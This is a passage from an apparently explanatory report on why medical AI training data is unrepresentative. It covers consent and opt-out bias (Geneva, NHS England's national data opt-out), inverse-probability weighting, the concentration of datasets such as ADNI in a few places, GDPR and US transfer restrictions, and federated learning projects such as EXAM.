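Reminders seem to help with postal requests, though less than the review suggests. It gives an average of 75.5% for postal studies with reminders, but the individual results it lists average 61%, compared with 53% for studies without reminders. The topic may also matter. Most of the 15 studies approached people about a condition they had, while the Geneva request went to everyone who had been in hospital and was about research that nobody had planned yet.

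A company that wants 200,000 old chest scans should therefore not expect an 84% consent rate, because the hospital would have to ask patients by post. Asking new patients at the registration desk would work better for future scans, but a high consent rate there would not be entirely reassuring, because people waiting to see a doctor may sign whatever the receptionist hands them.

#### What changes when silence means yes?

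The best evidence comes from the only randomised comparison in the review. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link children's vaccination records to their hospital records, and randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive either an opt-in or an opt-out letter. In the opt-in group, 21% agreed. In the opt-out group, 4% objected, leaving 96% in the study. Because the letters were assigned at random, about three-quarters of the mothers would presumably have neither opted in when sent the first letter nor objected when sent the second.

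In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school at about 16, and mothers with the highest household incomes were twice as likely as those with the lowest. The researchers found no significant differences by education or income in the opt-out group, but only 25 mothers objected, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

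Researchers in Minnesota asked 2,463 patients by post for permission to review their records. State law at the time counted people who did not answer as having agreed. About 3% refused, so 97% of the records were available. If the law had required patients to say yes, about 79% would have been available.

Because so few patients refuse, an opt-out also limits how much the dataset can differ from the target population. If 4% of patients object, a group that makes up half of all patients would still make up about 48% of the dataset, even if every objector belonged to it. If only 21% of patients opt in, the same group could in theory be missing entirely. Small groups do not have this protection, because a group that makes up 4% of patients could be missing under either rule.

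### Are the missing patients sicker?

In Geneva, the patients who agreed were sicker than those who didn't answer, probably in part because they were older. About a quarter of those who agreed had a moderate burden of long-term illness, compared with 17% of those who didn't answer. Many other studies have found the opposite.

*Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies, in which about two-thirds of patients consented overall. Patients who took part differed from those who did not, but not in a consistent direction. For example, seven of the 15 studies that reported age found no age difference. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for consent bias and has to measure it in each dataset.

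Even when most patients consent, the data can lack those who matter most for training a model. In the New Zealand breast cancer registry, 89% of patients consented to be included. But 13% of the women without recorded consent had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body, compared with 3% of those who consented. More than a quarter of women over 80 were missing, compared with 8% of those under 50. Some of the missing women may never have received the consent form, so the gap may be partly due to clinicians' hesitation to raise the subject with very ill patients.

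*The impact of consent on observational research* (Macleod and Watt, 2008) describes a review of the records of women with breast cancer in Scotland, done when consent was not required. The researchers later asked the women for consent as part of a questionnaire study and repeated the analysis using only those who agreed. This second analysis included no one whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when she first saw a doctor. Some of those women may have died before the researchers asked for consent.

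The missing patients can also differ in ways that a check of age and ethnicity would not reveal. In *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,202 men about to have their first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. The hospital asked them to join a study that involved a blood sample, a questionnaire and written consent, and 56% agreed. A waiver of consent let the researchers also see the records of the rest.

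The two groups had the same median age (64) and almost the same proportion of Black patients (59% of those who agreed and 61% of those who did not). But the biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who agreed and 69% of those who did not. The gap widened when the researchers compared men with similar ages and test results. A model trained only on the men who agreed would tend to underestimate the risk for the hospital's patients as a whole, 63% of whom had cancer. The study may overstate the effect of asking for records alone, since some men may have objected to the needle or the questionnaire.

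#### UK Biobank's healthy volunteers

UK Biobank asked even more of participants, who had to travel to an assessment centre, answer long questionnaires, have physical measurements taken and give blood. Only 5.5% of those invited took part. Fry and colleagues compared participants with the general population. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower among male participants and 56% lower among female participants. Cancer was 12% less common among the men and 18% among the women.

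A model that learned the risk of death from these volunteers could predict about half the true risk for an ordinary person in their early seventies. It might still rank patients fairly well, because a smoker with high blood pressure has a higher risk than a healthy non-smoker in both populations. But a doctor using its predictions to offer treatment above a fixed level of risk would miss many people who should get it.

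Effort may explain why UK Biobank attracted healthy people while Geneva's form attracted sick ones. Signing Geneva's form takes a minute, and someone with cancer who visits the hospital every month has more reason to care about its research than someone who once broke an arm. Effort can't be the whole explanation, since the New Zealand registry required only agreement and still lost many of its sickest patients.

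Patients whose conditions carry a stigma may have another reason not to share their data. In Geneva, about 21% of patients diagnosed with drug abuse consented. In a Dutch study of an epilepsy drug, included in the review by de Man and colleagues, patients taking antidepressants were also more likely to refuse or not respond.

### Who opts out in England?

Since May 2018, anyone registered with the NHS in England has been able to set a national data opt-out through an app, a website, a phone line or their GP practice. The opt-out prevents their confidential information from being used for most research and planning. Where the opt-out applied, NHS Digital, which used to run England's health data systems, removed the person's whole record before releasing a dataset.

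It is not entirely clear which data the opt-out covers. In February 2026, the health department told a public panel that it covers only identifiable data, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). The department said that whether it extends to pseudonymised data depends on guidance from the ICO. But researchers report that the NHS also applies the opt-out to many de-identified datasets. The government is now reforming the system.

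#### Two waves of objections

The first large wave of opt-outs followed care.data, a plan announced in 2013 to copy GP records into a national database without asking patients for consent. Many patients and doctors objected to the lack of information and the limited ways to refuse. NHS England abandoned the plan in 2016, but the opt-outs remained on file. Piel, Parkes and colleagues (2018) report in *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* that in December 2017, 3.07% of patients had told their GP practice not to pass on their records and 2.39% had told the central NHS body not to share them further, with some patients having done both.

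In May 2021, the government announced another central database of GP records, called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Patients had until 23 June to opt out before the first planned collection. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June, which raised the share of registered patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%.

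The government postponed the collection, but the rate did not fall back. It was 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.40% in January 2024. By 31 May 2026 it had reached 5.62%, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a series of surveys on attitudes to health data.

The rise linked to Palantir in 2026 is much smaller. James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs about roughly 60,000 opt-outs, which equal about 0.1% of England's population and less than a twentieth of the number in June 2021. Stanciuc reports that Frith wrote in a letter that the opt-out rate was below 1% before the 2021 plan. The published counts show that it was already almost 3%, so his comparison exaggerates the 2021 jump.

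#### Age, area and ethnicity

Working-age adults opt out most often. At the end of June 2021, the opt-out rate was 6.4% among people in their thirties, compared with 5.5% among those in their seventies, 2.8% among those aged 90 or over and 1.4% among children under ten. It was 5.5% for women and 4.4% for men. Geneva's form changed the age mix differently, keeping older patients but losing far more younger adults.

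Area makes a larger difference, with opt-out rates ranging from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship with deprivation. Some of the variation may reflect GPs' decisions more than patients'. An analysis of the 2017 figures suggested that a few practices had opted out their patients by default. A developer might therefore attribute a gap in the data to local mistrust when one practice's decision caused it.

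The evidence on ethnicity is old or indirect. The 2017 figures indicated that Black patients opted out more often than White or Asian patients, but Tazare and colleagues could not repeat that analysis because the data were not available. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* breaks opt-outs down by age, sex, area and deprivation, but not by ethnicity.

In the May 2026 survey, respondents from ethnic minorities were more likely than others to report having opted out. However, self-reports are evidently a poor guide to who is missing. Of all respondents, 27% thought they had opted out, almost five times the official rate, and women reported fewer opt-outs than men, although official figures show more among women.

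#### How much do the opt-outs change the data?

Opt-outs change the age and sex mix of the data very little. People in their thirties made up 14.8% of registered patients in June 2021 and 14.6% of those who had not opted out. Even Oldham's share of the national data would be only about 7% lower than its share of the population. Earlier studies found that a large research database of records from practices across the UK, which excludes people who opted out, was broadly representative of the UK population by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity up to May 2021.

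The lost records matter more for rare diseases. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study of 10 million adults designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's data, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

Opt-outs that are not random can also create false patterns. In an invented example, anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, but 5% of people with neither condition opt out, compared with 10% of people with one and 30% of people with both. Among those who remain, the odds of having the cancer are (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90), or 0.82, times as high for people with anxiety as for people without it. A model trained on their data would associate anxiety with a slightly lower risk of the cancer.

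Nobody knows whether real opt-outs follow such a pattern. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that opt-outs have had no material effect, because researchers who used the pandemic data would have complained loudly if they had found one. But researchers can't easily find an effect that depends on records they never see, so the small changes by age and sex support this view better than the absence of complaints does. Those changes don't show what has happened to small groups or particular diseases.

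### Does stronger privacy protection keep patients in the data?

Privacy protection could plausibly make training data more representative by building trust, even though consent rules appear to make it less so. If patients trust the people who use their records, fewer will opt out, and those who would otherwise have opted out may differ from the rest.

The timing of England's opt-outs supports part of this argument. Rates rose sharply after plans that gave patients little information or time, and they stayed high after the government backed down, so a better plan may not bring back people who have already opted out. *You Can't Have AI Both Ways* (Bak, Madai and colleagues, 2022) also cites care.data as an example of a permissive approach that damaged public trust.

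Doctors can influence the opt-out rate too. The British Medical Association said in July 2026 that it would help GPs remind patients of their right to opt out if it saw evidence of improper data use, according to Pulse's *BMA to urge GPs to promote data opt-outs*. A letter from a doctor could have a large effect, because 36% of respondents to the May 2026 survey did not know that they could opt out and 21% were unsure. When researchers in north-east England wrote directly to 4,577 people on a diabetes register, 10.4% opted out of the study (Hutton, Eccles and Grimshaw, 2008, *Ethical issues in implementation research*).

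The survey suggests that mistrust is only one reason for opting out. Among people who believed they had opted out, 64% were confident that the NHS protects data well, compared with 52% of all respondents. They were also more likely to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42% compared with 35%). Of those who remembered news about Palantir, 41% said it had made them more likely to opt out, and 29% said it had not. News about UK Biobank, whose data someone had offered for sale a few weeks earlier, had no clear effect.

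Opting out can also fail to remove a patient's data from the use they object to. The national opt-out does not currently apply to the NHS platform that Palantir supplies, as the health minister Zubir Ahmed confirmed in *NHS* (2026), a written parliamentary answer. A patient who opts out because of Palantir therefore stays on that platform but is missing from unrelated research. Patients can also file a legal objection to the platform itself, and 44,000 people had done so by late September, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026).

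These findings are a good reason to provide security, openness and a clear choice, but not to replace the opt-out with an opt-in. In Geneva, Swiss patients were 1.6 times as likely to be in the dataset as patients of other nationalities. To create the same imbalance in England, about 41% of one group would have to opt out if 5% of another did. The highest opt-out rate in any area in June 2021 was 11%.

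The comparison would change if many more people opted out. If everyone who believes they have opted out actually did so, the opt-out rate would approach 27%, and groups could differ much more. A badly handled AI project could cause this, though nothing in the figures since 2021 suggests that it is close.

Hospitals sometimes ask for consent even where the law might allow research without it. Bak and colleagues cite interviews in Bavaria, where researchers and data protection officers found the law vague and usually proceeded only with consent or fully anonymised data. Clearer guidance could reduce consent bias there without weakening anyone's legal protection.

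### Can weighting correct for the people who did not agree?

Inverse-probability weighting, which van Alten and colleagues used on UK Biobank, weights each patient by 1/s, where s comes from the selection formula. In Geneva, a Swiss patient would get a weight of 1/0.323, or 3.1, and a patient of another nationality 1/0.199, or 5.0.

The 6,592 Swiss patients who agreed would then represent about 20,400 people, and the roughly 3,670 foreign patients who agreed would represent about 18,450, which restores the original balance between the two groups. During training, a developer multiplies the model's error on each patient by that patient's weight, so a mistake about a foreign patient counts 1.6 times as much as the same mistake about a Swiss patient.

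Weighting costs some precision because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A standard approximation for the effective number of patients, where w is each patient's weight, is:

effective number = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the Geneva weights, this gives about 9,700, a loss of 6% from the actual 10,264 patients. Weighting UK Biobank removed most of the bias that van Alten and colleagues measured, but the loss was 68% because participation varied much more between people there.

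Weights correct only for the characteristics used to calculate them, so the nationality weights don't directly correct the shortage of young men in Geneva. A developer could calculate a separate consent rate for each combination of nationality, language, age and sex, but some combinations would contain very few patients who agreed, and each of those patients would have a very large influence on the model.

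Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who agreed resemble those who did not. This assumption failed in the prostate study, where the racial mix was almost identical among those who agreed and those who did not. Weighting by race would therefore leave the cancer rate at about 58%, when the true figure was 63%. In Geneva, each of the 143 patients with dementia who agreed would get a weight of 5.1, but people who can read and sign a form probably have milder dementia than those who can't. Weighting would restore the number of dementia patients but might still leave severe dementia almost absent.

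Measuring who is missing requires data on people who did not agree. Van Alten and colleagues had census records for the population that UK Biobank had invited. Bosmani and colleagues could use the records of patients who had not answered, because the hospital excluded only patients who had actively refused from this analysis. A stricter policy would have protected the patients who had not answered from even this limited use of their records, but nobody would have learned that so many of them were young or foreign.

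The characteristics of the 2,761 patients who refused are unknown, but this matters little for large groups. If all the refusers were Swiss, the correct weight for Swiss patients would be 3.5 instead of 3.1. If none were, the weight for other nationalities would be 5.8 instead of 5.0. The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If one in ten refusers had a diagnosis of drug abuse, the true consent rate for patients with that diagnosis would be 15%, not 21%, and each of those who agreed would need a weight of 6.6 instead of 4.8.

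Researchers in England have even less information about the missing patients. NHS Digital told them how many patients it had removed from each dataset but forbade them to try to identify those patients. They can use the published opt-out rates to weight by age, sex and area, where the gaps are mostly small. They have no such rates for individual diseases or, since 2017, for ethnicity, so they cannot calculate weights for the groups they have most reason to worry about.

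## Why do a few hospitals and countries supply most of the data?

Consent rules matter only at hospitals that share data. Several research teams have counted the sources of data in published medical AI, and all found that a few places supply most of it. Which countries lead seems to have changed since 2019.

### Counts by state and country

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) found 74 papers from 2015 to 2019 that used data from American patients to train a deep-learning model to help with diagnosis. In 56 of them, at least one group of patients could be traced to a particular state. Patients came from California in 22 of these studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Texas, which has about four times as many people as Massachusetts, appeared once, and 34 states did not appear. About one in five Americans lives in California, Massachusetts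 or New York, but according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, 71% of the studies used data from at least one of those three states, and about 60% used data from no other state.

The other 18 studies used only patient groups that spanned several states, many of them from national research consortia or company trials. These groups may have included some patients from the 34 missing states.

Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) made a similar count for the whole world in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*. Their search found 30,576 papers from 2019, and a language model trained on 2,000 they had checked by hand picked out 7,314 as relevant. Reviewers then read two random samples of 300 and could identify the country of the data in 505 papers. The United States supplied 40.8% of these datasets, China 13.7%, the United Kingdom 6.7% and Germany 5.7%.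 Two came from Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa.

The percentages are rough. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large in samples of this size, so the reviewers may have labelled papers differently. One sample also includes four datasets labelled as North Korean that probably came from South Korea.

Relative to population, only the American data were over-represented, though Celi and colleagues describe the Chinese data that way too. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and its share of the data was roughly 10 times as large. China has about 18% of the world's people, and its share of the data was about three-quarters of that.

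Two more recent audits put China ahead. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) reviewed 390 studies of models meant to guide clinicians' decisions, though its country counts add up to slightly more than 390. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) examined 171 studies of models already in clinical use, and 164 of those studies reported where the patients lived. It counted the patients used to evaluate each model, who were not necessarily the patients whose data trained it.

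| Audit | What it counted | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Datasets in papers from 2019 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| Otokiti and colleagues | Published clinical models | 17.7% | 31.8%, with Taiwan and Hong Kong | 3.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Evaluations of models in use, to January 2024 | 18.9% | 28.7% | 6.7% |

The audits used different searches and counted different things, so the table can't establish a trend. Otokiti and colleagues also warn that their sample may contain too many Chinese studies. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that most medical AI is trained on data from American patients. The poorest countries have gained little representation. Chen and colleagues found no study from a low-income country, and most samples from China and the United States came from affluent regions or cities.

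#### Eye and skin images

Public image collections are similarly concentrated. Khan, Liu and colleagues reviewed public eye-image datasets for *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They found 94 open datasets, mostly from Asia, North America and Europe, with more than 500,000 images in total. Diabetic eye disease, glaucoma and macular degeneration were overrepresented.

A companion review of skin cancer images by Wen, Khan and colleagues, published in the same journal the following year, found 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Of the 14 datasets that named a country, 11 came only from Europe, North America or Oceania. Skin type was recorded for only 2,436 images across the collections reviewed. Ten of these showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin.

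Reporting is still patchy, particularly for eye models. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found information about the training data for only 27 of 37 studies, and only seven of those gave the patients' average age. When developers don't publish these facts, a hospital can't judge whether a model was trained on patients like its own.

### How ADNI became the default

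Of the fields examined here, dementia research depends most on a single dataset. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has followed volunteers in the United States and Canada for two decades, collecting brain scans, memory tests, genetic data and spinal fluid samples. *Artificial intelligence for diagnostic and prognostic neuroimaging in dementia* (Borchert, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 255 studies published up to early 2021 that used AI on brain images or recordings to diagnose neurodegenerative disease or predict its course. Of these, 181 (71%) used ADNI, and no other named dataset appeared more than five times. Only 22 studies used more than one dataset.

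Researchers outside the United States also contributed to this. The first author worked in the United States in about 17% of the 255 studies, or roughly 43, so teams led from other countries produced at least 138 of the ADNI studies. China had the largest share of first authors, at 26%. A model built in Shanghai may therefore have learned only from North Americans, yet an audit based on author addresses would record it as Chinese.

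ADNI is popular partly because it is easy to get. Applicants accept a standard agreement and promise not to identify participants or pass on their records. LONI, the laboratory that hosts the data, reproduces this agreement in its *AIBL Data Use Agreement*. Applicants don't have to negotiate with the dozens of clinics that recruited the volunteers. *The informatics of ADNI* (2024) reports that more than 26,000 investigators in 169 countries have obtained access and produced over 5,600 publications.

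Each paper that uses ADNI gives the next team another reason to choose it. Researchers can compare a new method directly with earlier ones tested on the same scans, and reviewers will probably ask for that comparison. This is useful for science, and without ADNI many of these studies would have used a few dozen patients from one clinic. But as a result, a dataset first chosen for convenience can stay in use for twenty years.

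The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) dataset has 2,517 participants with an average age of 73, according to *About the dataset*, a page by the brain imaging laboratory PennLINC. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* notes that they are predominantly White and highly educated. To correct this, ADNI aims in its current phase to recruit at least half of its new participants from under-represented groups, but the older scans will remain in the dataset.

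The dataset also influences which questions researchers ask. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, points out that many ADNI models sort people into healthy, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's disease groups because these are the dataset's labels. A doctor in a memory clinic, however, usually wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms. Borchert and colleagues found only two studies on vascular dementia, a common condition that ADNI was not designed to study.

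Later reviews suggest that reliance on ADNI has fallen only slightly, if at all. *Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems of Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, found that about 65% of studies used ADNI and about 45% used only ADNI. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies from the past decade and found that only about 4% tested their model on a truly independent group of patients.

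ADNI has so many users that one mistake can affect a whole field. According to its *Data Advisory*, ADNI removed data from 78 participants in March 2026 after a review raised a serious quality concern. It separately withdrew 140 image series, about 16% of one type, and told users to delete their copies and any analyses based on them. A laboratory in Munich had spotted that error. Such errors are more likely to be found when a dataset has thousands of users, whereas a flaw in one hospital's private dataset could easily go unnoticed.

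### Why large teaching hospitals have an advantage

Unless the data is in a shared dataset like ADNI, a developer usually has to reach an agreement with each hospital. Lawyers negotiate the contract, a committee reviews the project, and engineers learn how the hospital stores its records. Much of this work is the same whatever the hospital's size.

Suppose this work costs the chest-scan company €40,000 per hospital. Getting 200,000 scans from one teaching hospital would then cost €0.20 per scan. Getting the same number from 20 district hospitals, at 10,000 scans each, would cost €800,000, or €4 per scan. A company that wants the most scans for its money will sign with the teaching hospital alone and leave out patients who go only to the district hospitals.

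The price per scan is misleading, however, because the 200,000th scan from one hospital improves a model much less than the first scan from a new hospital. Teaching hospitals also treat patients referred by other hospitals, who tend to have rarer or more severe disease. A company that plans to sell to district hospitals should want some of their scans even at twenty times the price.

The hospital has fixed costs too. It needs digital records and staff to assess the legal basis, extract the scans and answer the developer's questions. A teaching hospital often has a research office that does this every month. In a small hospital, the data protection officer may be handling the first such request of their career, and refusing is the safest answer. Together, the law firm's checklists and the hospital's caution keep small hospitals' patients out of the data, even though nobody decided to exclude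 them.

Researchers also tend to train models on data from their own hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Bulk of clinical AI systems’ data comes from just 3 states* attributes the American pattern to researchers who work at prestigious coastal medical centres and have access to those centres' data.

HIPAA applies in all 50 American states, so it alone cannot explain why California appeared in 22 studies and Texas in one. California also has stricter medical privacy rules than many states. The location of researchers, money and digital records explains the difference better than privacy law does.

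Funding for medical AI is also uneven within Europe. Bak and colleagues report that projects in each of the top-funded countries received around €80 million from the EU's main research programme between 2014 and 2020, while those in the lowest-funded countries received around €100,000. Even if every country had applied the GDPR identically, one with 800 times the funding would have produced more datasets. The law can widen this gap, because well-funded hospitals can afford the lawyers they need when the rules are unclear.

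### Which data are hardest to obtain?

Audits cover the data that developers used, not the data they requested but couldn't get, so they are only indirect evidence of which types are hardest to obtain. Images seem to be among the easiest. Radiology accounted for 40.4% of the papers that Celi and colleagues classified, while psychiatry, which relies heavily on clinicians' notes, accounted for about 3%. The difference is partly because AI is well suited to images and partly because hospitals usually store scans in a standard digital format.

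Borchert and colleagues' review allows a clearer comparison because it covers several types of data for the same group of diseases. All 24 studies of electrical or magnetic brain activity used recordings from the researchers' own institutions. The largest had 272 participants, and 13 had fewer than 50. These recordings are cheap to make, so the shortage comes from too little sharing. Of the 17 studies that included patients with dementias other than Alzheimer's disease, 14 used data from local hospitals or memory clinics. Most had 60 to 100 patients, and some had as few as 15 with a particular diagnosis.

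Free-text notes and genomes are also hard to obtain because they are difficult to de-identify. MIMIC is popular partly because it is one of very few sources that give outside researchers large numbers of real clinical notes. Records that combine several types of data are harder still to obtain. Even Foresight, which had national coverage, lacked notes, blood tests and scans.

Openly available data are the exception. In Otokiti and colleagues' sample, only 16% of models used data that anyone could obtain without special permission.

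### Sending patient data outside the EU

If a developer is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Chapter V of the GDPR requires a European hospital to have a recognised way to protect the personal data it sends there, in addition to the legal basis and the Article 9 exception. If a company in Boston logs in to a secure processing environment in Paris and views patients' records, that normally counts as a transfer even though the files stay in Europe.

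The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. A hospital can then send data there almost as it would to another member state. Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have such decisions. The Commission renewed the UK's in December 2025 for six years.

Transfers to most other countries usually rely on standard contractual clauses, a contract pre-written by the Commission. The recipient promises to protect the data, accepts checks on its compliance and lets patients enforce some of its promises in a European court. The parties can add terms but cannot weaken the Commission's text.

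If neither route is available, Article 49 allows transfers in specific situations, such as when the patient explicitly consents after being warned of the risks. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly and don't accept them as a basis for routine transfers. Relying on consent would also bring back consent bias.

#### Schrems II

Transferring data to the United States became much harder on 16 July 2020, when the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which thousands of American companies received European data. The case, known as Schrems II, arose from Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook sending his data to America. The court found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court.

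The Court left the standard clauses in place but required the sender to check first whether the law of the destination country would let the recipient comply with them. If it would not, the sender must add protection or stop the transfer. So a hospital that wanted to send scans to Boston had to assess American surveillance law, and few hospitals have the staff to do that.

After the judgment, the EDPB gave hospitals some help by accepting pseudonymisation as extra protection if the key stays in Europe and foreign authorities could not identify the patients with other information they hold. Chest scans with coded numbers might meet these conditions, but genomes or long, detailed medical histories are less likely to.

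In July 2023 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, after the US government had limited surveillance and set up a court to review complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the decision, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. Since the Court of Justice has struck down two earlier arrangements, a hospital planning a ten-year study would be unwise to depend on the current one alone.

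The framework helps companies more than universities. Only organisations that the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation oversees can join, which excludes most non-profit hospitals and universities. A commercial AI developer in Boston may therefore be able to receive European scans under the adequacy decision, while a nearby teaching hospital needs the standard clauses. The new limits on surveillance also apply to data sent under the clauses, so the required legal assessment is easier than in 2021.

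#### Research with US federal agencies

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can use neither route. It is not eligible for the framework, and it says that, as a federal agency, it cannot sign clauses that would subject it to foreign courts and inspections. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a long-running study of type 2 diabetes because the NIH could not give the guarantees the institute wanted. The Schrems II judgment made this problem worse two years later.

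In a 2021 report on sharing health data for research, three federations of European academies counted more than 5,000 projects in 2019 in which the NIH collaborated with researchers in the European Economic Area. The rules could affect these projects, though not all of them involved sending personal data. The GDPR allows special arrangements between public authorities, but a data protection authority has to approve them. Some teams instead analyse the data in Europe and send only summary results, which works for comparing average blood sugar but not for training an image model in the United States.

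The rules restrict data transfers out of Europe but not into it. A developer in Berlin can download MIMIC after a short course, while a developer in Boston who wants equivalent records from Berlin may need a year of legal work. This makes American patients more common in European training sets and keeps European patients out of American ones. However, this imbalance cannot have caused the pattern that Celi and colleagues found, because the papers they reviewed appeared in 2019, only a year after the GDPR took effect and before Schrems II, and many used much older datasets.

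### American limits on foreign access

The United States also restricts access to data for national security reasons. A Justice Department rule, in force since 8 April 2025, forbids or restricts deals that would give certain countries access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) explains that the rule follows an order President Biden issued in February 2024. The rule covers health data on more than 10,000 people and human genomes from more than 100. It applies even when identities have been removed, so it can still cover a file that HIPAA no longer does.

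The NIH's ban on access to its controlled databases began four days earlier. It applies to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). The ban covers 21 databases, according to University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025). The databases hold data on subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and addiction. The ban also ended projects already under way, an NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). In October 2025 the NIH extended the policy to human samples such as blood and tissue, from which a laboratory could produce the same genetic data.

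These limits leave American patients in the datasets but stop some people from using them. China is the country most affected because its researchers publish so many medical AI papers. Chinese researchers will probably rely more on data from Chinese patients, and China restricts the export of those patients' genetic data. Each country's models could then fit its own population better but would be harder to test on patients from the other country.

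### Federated learning

If hospitals can't send patient records to a developer, they can train the model on site through federated learning. A central server sends a copy of the model to each participating hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' scans, which never leave the hospital, and sends back the changed parameters. The server averages the copies and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens of rounds.

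In the standard method, called federated averaging, the new model is:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that hospital k sends back, nₖ is its number of patients, and n is the total number of patients. If one hospital has 9,000 patients and the other has 1,000, the larger hospital's copy counts for 90% of the average. A small hospital can therefore take part in federated learning and still have little influence on the model. The organisers can choose different weights, for example to match the target population, but a copy trained on very few patients is unreliable, and giving it more weight would spread its errors to every hospital that uses the shared model.

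Patients and scanners also differ between hospitals, so the hospitals' copies of the model can drift apart between rounds. A variant called FedProx discourages this by having each hospital minimise its usual error plus a penalty, (μ/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w is the hospital's copy and w₀ is the shared model it received. A larger μ keeps the copies closer together but lets each one learn less from its hospital's patients.

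In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, Hoang (2025) tested both methods on ADNI scans. Earlier experiments had often divided a dataset at random, which makes the simulated hospitals unrealistically similar. Hoang kept each clinic's scans together and divided the clinics among two, three or four simulated hospitals. FedProx matched or exceeded the accuracy of a model trained on all the scans in one place. This is encouraging, but ADNI's clinics, unlike ordinary hospitals, follow a common scanning protocol, and the final test used only 100 people.

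Hoang also added noise to the parameters to protect participants. A method that adjusted the noise during training reached 80.4% accuracy with two simulated hospitals. But the experiments used ε values from 100 to 2,000. Under the differential privacy formula given earlier, even an ε of 100 allows one person's data to make a result e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so the formal guarantee provides practically no protection.

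#### EXAM: 20 institutions and one model

EXAM, a project published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, trained a model across 20 institutions in several countries. The model used chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests from about 16,000 patients with COVID-19 symptoms to predict how much oxygen each would need over the next one to three days. The institutions prepared their data in a common format, trained copies of the model on their own machines and shared only its parameters.

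The shared model averaged more than 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was 16% better, on average, than models that individual sites trained only on their own data. When the researchers tested each model on the other sites' patients, the shared model's advantage grew to 38%. The comparison shows the value of more varied data, but not that federated learning beats pooling the records, because nobody could pool them.

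The team then tested the model at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not helped train it, including small ones on the islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. At the largest of the three, it identified 95% of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out those outcomes for 88% of the others. Small hospitals thus took part in EXAM mainly as test sites for the finished model.

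#### What the hospitals still have to agree

Federated learning trains a model inside each hospital, but this is still a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis, an Article 9 exception and usually ethical approval. It removes a barrier in countries such as Germany, where the main obstacle is passing records to third parties, but it doesn't help where the law requires consent for the research itself.

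Sharing parameters can also cause legal problems, because researchers have shown in experiments that they can reconstruct training images from the updates participants send. If an update contains personal data, sending it to a server in the United States is a transfer under the GDPR. Secure aggregation reduces the risk of reconstruction by encrypting the updates so that the server can read only their sum. The hospitals also have to check whether the finished model is anonymous before they release it.

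The participants still need a contract, and a project with 20 hospitals needs 20 signatories. They have to decide who runs the server, who owns the model, who may sell it and what happens if a hospital withdraws. They also have to agree on how to label scans, because the central team can't open the files to check whether one hospital has recorded "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia and another has not.

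Federated learning is more work for a small hospital than sending the files. The hospital needs a suitable computer, someone to install the software behind its firewall and a clinician to label the cases. Few hospitals of any size have set this up. Teo and colleagues reviewed 612 papers on federated learning in healthcare for *Cell Reports Medicine* in 2024 and found that only about 5% described a real-life application.

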